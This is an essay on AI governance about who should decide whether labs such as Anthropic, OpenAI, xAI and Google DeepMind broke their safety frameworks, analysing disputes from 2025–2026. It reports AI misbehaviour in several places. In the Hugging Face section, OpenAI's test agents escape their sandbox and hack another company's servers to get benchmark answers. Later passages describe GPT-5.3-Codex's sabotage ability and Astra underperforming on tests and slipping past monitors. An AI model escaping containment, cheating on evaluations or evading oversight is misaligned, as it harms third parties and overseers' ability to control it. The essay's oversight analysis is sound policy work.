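# Who should decide whether an AI lab has broken its own safety commitments

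## What a safety framework promises and what counts as breaking it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control, and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The early frameworks were voluntary, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

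Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, and say that even senior managers and the board may lack this information. So when somebody accuses a company of breaking its framework, it matters a good deal whose finding counts. The answer depends partly on what these documents contain, and many of their sentences are not promises.

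### One threshold and its safeguard

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

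For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving on what it calls its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale from earlier versions of the policy). The main protection is a set of classifier guards, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The protections also include access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from the guards, testing and bug bounties to find "jailbreaks" (inputs that get past the safeguards), and security controls. The guards must be at least as robust as the company's first version.

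Much of that promise is definite, but Anthropic adds that the specifics may change so long as the measures stay equally robust or better. Elsewhere in the same policy, it makes a looser promise about its Risk Reports, the public assessments of its models' dangers that it issues every three to six months. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard and openly reported it, it would seem to keep this promise but break the ASL-3 one. Somebody has to decide which promise governs, and a footnote complicates that decision by describing the column containing the ASL-3 promise as an overview of commitments made elsewhere.

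OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same structure with different wording. It sorts models into tiers, and a model enters the second tier for biological and chemical risk when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough further safeguards. That rule is firm, but it relies on OpenAI's discretion, because whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside advice.

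### Hard commitments and public goals

Anthropic is unusually open about which of its statements are binding. Its policy requires it to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade itself. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027, and "moderate confidence" of success. It completed the goal on October 6, 2026, and announced this on October 19. If Anthropic had missed the target date, it would have broken its policy only if it then failed to discuss the miss in its Risk Reports, as it commits to do.

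Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are weaker than its goals. They describe what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low if every developer followed them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer pauses while others continue. A few commitments depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

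The remaining unconditional commitments are mostly procedural: publishing on schedule, disclosing each redaction, showing the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and keeping a channel for staff to report violations. An examiner can verify these by checking dates and requesting documents. Promises about how safe the models will be are more often qualified with "expect to" or an explicit refusal to guarantee the outcome.

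### A breach is different from a bad framework

A company breaches its safety framework when it fails to do what the version in force at the time required. The failure may not have been dangerous, and a company with no breaches may still be unsafe. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which examine whether a company does what its framework says, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and how the company carries it out are enough to control the risk.

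In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own shortfalls, which were mild examples of non-compliance. It had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The late tests were a clear breach, but little was at stake. Omitting the techniques looks like a smaller lapse on paper but is arguably more serious, because if a test underestimates a model's ability, the model can cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

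Conversely, a lab can comply fully with its framework while creating high risk, and Anthropic's policy openly allows for this. The company promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, but it may still proceed if it explains why the benefits justify them. A compliance reviewer who found that explanation in the right place would report no violation.

Anthropic handles the two kinds of examination separately. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and it limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also comment on the reasoning in a Risk Report and on the level of risk. This division is sensible, but it can't be fully maintained when a framework requires a "strong argument" or "acceptable" risk, because nobody can check compliance with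 those terms without judging whether the argument is strong or the risk acceptable.

### Four acts inside one decision

Deciding whether a company has broken its safety framework involves four separate acts: finding the facts, interpreting what the framework required, declaring whether the facts amount to a breach, and choosing what happens next.

Suppose Anthropic replaced its classifier guards with cheaper ones. The first task would be to measure how many jailbreaks get past the old guards and the new ones. The second would be to decide whether the commitment's phrase "at least as robust" refers to the average attack or the worst one. If the change was a breach, someone would then have to declare it under their own name, and someone would have to choose the consequence, which might be a repair, a public notice, a fine or the withdrawal of the model. An engineer is well placed to do the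 first task but has no special standing in the other three.

Events in November 2026 show that the acts are separate in practice. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to that automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and to other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

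Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company now said it had met its threshold on automated research, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, the safety report published with that model and dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, and the policy's wording supports this, because the doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it.

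Crossing a threshold is a breach only if the promised safeguards are missing. In this episode, METR examined the facts, while Anthropic interpreted the policy and determined whether the threshold had been met. The policy explicitly gives Anthropic that role by stating that the threshold is met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. That determination can trigger a duty to obtain outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted, which METR's opinion could not have done, however well founded.

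Companies also carry out most of the other acts themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receives reports of violations and makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Anthropic investigates the reports itself and chooses the corrective action. Its board gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice when a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. Anthropic can choose whether to notify the public. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company uses internal legal and compliance reviews to check that staff follow it.

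These responsibilities could also be divided differently. An outside reviewer could find the facts and declare the breach while the company chooses the consequence. Homewood and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from no delay to holding back certain releases until the company complies in every area. A court could interpret the text instead of the company and leave the technical fact-finding to experts.

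### Which document binds

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" (quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff; Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer that fails to comply faces a civil penalty. The requirement applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses its best-known safety document to meet this requirement.

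On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, as current and described it as "a voluntary framework". Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own tiers for cyber, weapons, sabotage and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with the law, while the older policy would remain voluntary. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in its separate compliance documents.

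OpenAI made a similar division on May 28, 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the company's framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a fuller, unpublished text presumably exists. OpenAI still calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current law. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models used internally.

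So the law may not enforce the promises the public knows about. If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, it would breach its Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether it had also violated SB 53 would depend on whether its Frontier Compliance Framework contained the same promise. Breaking a voluntary policy may still have legal consequences, though. OpenAI's statutory document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases, and lawyers could argue over whether that makes the appendix binding. Kodama and Chen also list false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the possible violations of SB 53, so a company that broke its voluntary policy and then claimed to have kept it might be liable for the claim.

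Anthropic has a respectable reason for keeping two documents. It wants its policy to concentrate on the measures it considers most central, without expanding to cover every legal obligation, and a company that risked a fine for each sentence of its most ambitious document would probably write a less ambitious one. But no public body enforces promises that appear only in the voluntary document. The law's design also limits what can be enforced. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify their claims about it. A company that promises little under such a law therefore has few commitments it could break. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, narrows the gap somewhat because, according to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks.

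### Four candidates and five tests

Four kinds of decision-maker have serious support. The company's own board could decide, since it already has authority over the executives who run the framework. An outside auditor could examine the company under contract and report whether it complied. A regulator or court could make a legally binding finding. Finally, a monitor could decide. A monitor is an outside person or firm placed inside the company by a court order or a settlement with the government to check that it keeps specified obligations, and the company usually pays for it.

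Any decider must first be independent, meaning it can find against the company without losing money, position or future work. Anthropic, for example, sets conditions for its external reviewers. The reviewing organization may hold no financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the review may have no close personal ties to anyone there, and the reviewer's revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

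Access means being able to see the evidence, including evidence the company would rather not show, and to tell others what it contains. METR saw extensive private data for its November review. In exchange, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Whoever judges whether a lab has broken its commitments must understand how tests for dangerous AI abilities can give misleading results, and must also know how to collect evidence and apply a written rule to it. Few organizations have both skills, which is why Homewood and colleagues consider pairing an accounting firm with a firm that evaluates AI models.

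The speed of a review matters because labs replace their models quickly. METR published its conclusions sixteen weeks after the July date they referred to, and four days before the date on the system card for Anthropic's next model. A finding published after a model has been replaced can correct the record, but it can no longer prevent that model's release.

The last test is the power to impose consequences, which varies widely among the four. A board can stop a release the same day, while an auditor can usually only report its findings. If the contract forbids publication, the report may go only to the company that paid for it.

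## Disputed breaches from 2025 and 2026

Most accusations against AI labs in 2025 and 2026 came from outsiders who could not compel the labs to answer. The most persistent accuser is the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston. Its public dashboard logs changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of those policies. The group has no right to inspect a lab's records, so it mostly compares what a company promised with what the company later published. It took part in three disputes with OpenAI in 2026, and each time OpenAI acted on its own view of its obligations.

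### The misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute concerned one entry in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The table lists what OpenAI will do when a model reaches each threshold. The disputed entry, for High cybersecurity, begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their work, so these safeguards protect OpenAI from its own model.

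That entry contains no further condition, but the neighboring column, which describes the risk, does. There OpenAI writes that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around its monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. By long-range autonomy, OpenAI means the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to mount something like a cyberattack without human direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong from when the framework came out in April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High cyber rating triggers, but added "probably".

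On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability. Its safeguards against malicious users included a two-stage monitor on conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions.

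OpenAI had much less in place against misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. The gap mattered because Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model scored almost perfectly at sabotaging AI research when told to, although only on short tasks in a sandbox. Apollo also found that the model seldom deceived anyone covertly.

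Within days of the release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, and the group treated the Preparedness Framework as the one the law required OpenAI to follow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the group also argued OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

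OpenAI had already addressed the charge in a note in the system card before anyone made it. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internally deployed model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions. After the accusation, a spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework.

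This defense depends on OpenAI's reading of the clause and on its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The claim is less certain than the reading, because OpenAI admits in the same system card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and has had to rely on substitutes. So even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, its compliance depended on its own staff's judgment that the model lacked an ability they could not measure well.

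Nobody with authority ruled on the dispute before OpenAI released the model, so the company's interpretation prevailed by default. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny one.

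### The Hugging Face break-in and the Critical threshold

The second dispute was about Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

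OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can end the halt by writing that standard, and it decides what the standard should be. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks of such a model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

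In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in this on July 21. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller role.

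Several details bear on the threshold. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents exploited two zero-days in Hugging Face's systems, as well as others in the software they used to escape. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. The intrusion lasted for days without human direction. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the classifiers that protect its public products. These changes excuse some of the behavior but have little bearing on the rating, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards.

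Outside experts soon said that the models seemed to meet the definition of Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, July 25, 2026) quotes Johnston as saying that "a plain reading" of the definition would put the models in that category. Calvin agreed and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

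Johnston also pointed out the most likely defense, which is that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more severe kind of flaw than the agents had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. But that defense would only block the first route to Critical, because the second has no severity requirement. An examiner would have to ask whether the attack strategy was novel, whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target, and whether "solve this benchmark" was the kind of high-level goal the framework was meant to cover.

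In their second complaint, the experts returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had said then that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It now had models that had worked for days on their own, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later said that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, and that its improved system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That admission is awkward for OpenAI on its own reading of the clause. It might still reply that a test run is not a "large-scale internal deployment", and the dispute would again be about wording.

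OpenAI did not say whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson told Nolan that the incident was unprecedented and that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. On July 28, OpenAI said it would take the matter to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework after the review was complete. It had brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior, but its own bodies were still responsible for the rating.

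On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In its August 26 account, it called the incident a "warning shot" but gave no rating for the internal research model that had done most of the damage. By then OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it, without saying whether the framework required it to stop using the model. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, so a court may eventually make findings about it.

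### What OpenAI did when it rated a model Critical

The halt pledge soon came up again over Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model that had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It described these steps as a way for "further development of this model" to proceed safely, so development continued.

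OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In response to the break-in, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and was meant to let OpenAI harden its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI said that overall it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

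OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was in progress. The timing is uncomfortable because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. That was weaker than a promise, but it gave readers a reason not to worry about how thin the rules for Critical models were.

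OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after adding new safety and security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. It had done something similar to an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

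Whether this kept the pledge depends on what "halt" and "specified" mean. If "halt" means stopping all development, OpenAI did not halt, because smaller training runs continued throughout. If the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, it could argue that its August 7 security requirements did so, and that every later pause was more than the pledge required. OpenAI could also argue that the duty had not yet begun in August, because it did not confirm the rating until September 1. But in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High simply because it could not rule out High capability, which weakens that argument. OpenAI did spend money and time on these delays, and a reviewer might well find that it met the purpose of the pledge, but no outside reviewer had to agree before the model went on sale.

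### The missing risk tiers

The third accusation against OpenAI concerned paperwork, specifically its legally binding Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The framework lists four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and provides no table of tiers.

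OpenAI partly hedges its promise to use the tiers. It says it estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable", but in a later passage it says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It records the results in a model report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches".

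OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category or had a section corresponding to one. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

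OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the Frontier Governance Framework describes work that OpenAI does under the older Preparedness Framework, and the ratings in the system cards are the results of that work.

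That reply is fairly good for cyber risk. The description of tier 3 is almost word for word the definition of Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. It is much weaker for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement but has no rating for loss of control as a whole, so readers could not work out the tier for that risk.

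OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes get past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. A model belongs in tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. Someone had to decide whether sometimes getting past monitors in certain tasks met that standard. If OpenAI did, it did not include its answer in the system card.

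OpenAI could also cite the text in its defense, arguing that tiers were not "practicable" for a category it still calls largely exploratory, or that it had recorded them in another report. It made neither argument in its published reply. When Forlini reported the dispute in mid-September, it had not gone beyond an accusation and a denial.

### Complaints against xAI and Google DeepMind

The complaint against xAI was simpler. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. In February 2025, xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders. By Gallagher's account, the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. This account comes from the accuser's side, but the dates are easy to check, and whether xAI was late does not depend on how its commitment is interpreted.

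xAI's next problem involved more interpretation. Its August framework contained an unusually clear rule: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. The objection is reasonable as an argument about danger, but the question for a compliance review would be whether xAI had written an exception for coding models into its rule.

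Google DeepMind faced a complaint in 2025 for making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a safety report on it. A dispute in February 2026 raised a harder issue. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

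When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so its existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users had been running an unannounced new model in the meantime. The inference is plausible, but only someone with access to Google's records could confirm it. Even if the underlying model was the same, the jump in the score is a problem for Google, because a material increase in performance calls for new evaluations.

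### What each dispute turned on

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was first about wording, and then about the model's autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. In the Hugging Face dispute, the parties largely agreed about what the agents had done but disagreed about what the Critical definition meant. The question about Astra is what OpenAI meant by a halt. The argument over risk tiers was mainly about which document applies. The Midas Project asked for ratings under the statutory framework, and OpenAI pointed to ratings under its voluntary one.

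Anyone could settle the complaints about xAI's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report by checking dates. The Grok Code Fast 1 dispute was about the scope of a rule. The Deep Think dispute was mainly about which model was running. This was hidden from outsiders, but an engineer with access to Google's systems could probably have established it in an afternoon.

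## The case for letting the company's own board decide

Many of the disputes of 2025 and 2026 depended on facts that insiders knew and their accusers could only guess, such as which model was running or what the drafters of a rule had meant. A board can question any employee and read any record without negotiating access. It can also ask the engineers who designed a test whether a result means what it seems to mean, which is hard to learn from a published safety report.

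A board can act quickly, too. It can stop a release the same day it learns that a safeguard has failed, while an outside reviewer would still be asking for documents. It can also keep the evidence secret, which matters because proving a breach might mean showing how to get past a classifier guard or where a security system is weak. Anthropic restricts such information even among its own staff. Until July 2026, it promised fully unredacted Risk Reports to everyone with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, because some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive.

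Directors also have legal duties. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, they can be personally liable if they act in bad faith by failing to set up a system for monitoring the company's legal compliance or by ignoring the warnings it produces. Delaware's courts established this in the 1996 Caremark case. In 2019 they allowed a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no regular process for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Since SB 53 makes a company's statutory framework binding, directors who ignored repeated breaches of it might face similar suits. The threat is fairly remote, though, because the shareholders who bring these cases must show bad faith and may have profited from the release in question.

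These arguments support giving the decision to a board that hears about problems early and is willing to overrule its executives. Whether a lab has such a board depends on how it divides the work internally.

### How Anthropic handles a suspected breach

At Anthropic, executives make most of the decisions, and the board usually learns of them afterwards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report. They decide whether it assesses the danger adequately and whether to go ahead with a model. They then send their decision, the report and the staff's feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

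The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. Anthropic would struggle to hide a breach of this rule from its directors, because they would know they hadn't approved the report. But the two executives would presumably decide whether the argument played "a major role", and therefore whether approval is needed.

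The Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting roles. The officer interprets the policy and receives reports of violations, but also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and reviews major contracts. If an employee reports that a release broke the policy, the officer may be the person who approved that release and chose the interpretation that allowed it.

Anthropic has partly addressed this. Staff can make complaints anonymously or under their own names, and they can take them to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer's conduct go to at least one director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported.

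The Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who investigates a complaint or who decides whether it is substantiated. That decision helps determine whether the board hears of the complaint promptly or only in a quarterly update. The updates include complaints that Anthropic rejected, so a director could ask why the company rejected one, though perhaps three months later.

Anthropic widened its channels for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and published the new rules in March. Staff can now also ask informally whether something would violate the policy. But AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that the rules covered only that policy, and that Anthropic handled other violations of law under policies it had not published. Anthropic might therefore handle a breach of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to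 comply with SB 53, under a procedure that outsiders cannot examine.

Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must carry one out. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. So people outside management can get a review even if executives don't want one.

These powers apply only to Risk Reports, and the Trust cannot use them to have a staff complaint investigated. It could have some breaches reviewed indirectly, because each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic described in the previous one. But the review may stay private, and neither the Trust nor the reviewer is responsible for declaring a breach.

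### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI gives some of its directors a stronger formal role. In May 2024, it set up the Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the directors leading the committee, but he had left it by September (Morris, 2024).

The committee's present position results largely from a negotiation over OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to object in return for promises set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms.

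Under the memorandum, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. A contract gives the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It can therefore act without finding a breach, and can avoid arguments about wording like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

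Other terms concern the directors' motives and information:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything further they receive on AI safety.
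- If the foundation and the company disagree about the staff and services the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.
- The attorney general gets regular meetings and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The memorandum does not require the committee to investigate an alleged breach of a safety framework or to publish its findings. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions count as safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, says there is no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and without staff of their own, they would have to rely on evidence from the people whose conduct they were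 judging.

The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides the committee's chair, who served only on the foundation's board. OpenAI met that requirement about six weeks early, on September 9, 2026, when the foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment to its board and to the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company issued a year after the memorandum, counts nine of the foundation's eleven directors as still sitting on both boards.

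Christiano adds serious expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

He also seems willing to disagree with management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years.

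Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, review how the company will respond when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Their members have plenty of technical knowledge, but they work for the company they would have to judge.

### What Anthropic found when it reviewed itself

The best public example of a lab judging its own compliance is still Anthropic's review of October 2024. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, Anthropic reported two lapses that concerned what its policy required. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin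 meant to show that a model could be scaled up considerably before reaching a threshold.

The review shows what insiders can contribute. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily, and outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them. Its engineers could also explain that they had used the three extra days to improve the tests, which a reviewer checking only dates would miss. Nobody could be confident of keeping the promised buffer, because existing techniques could not predict so precisely how abilities would grow. A strict outside examiner might therefore have demanded a number that meant very little.

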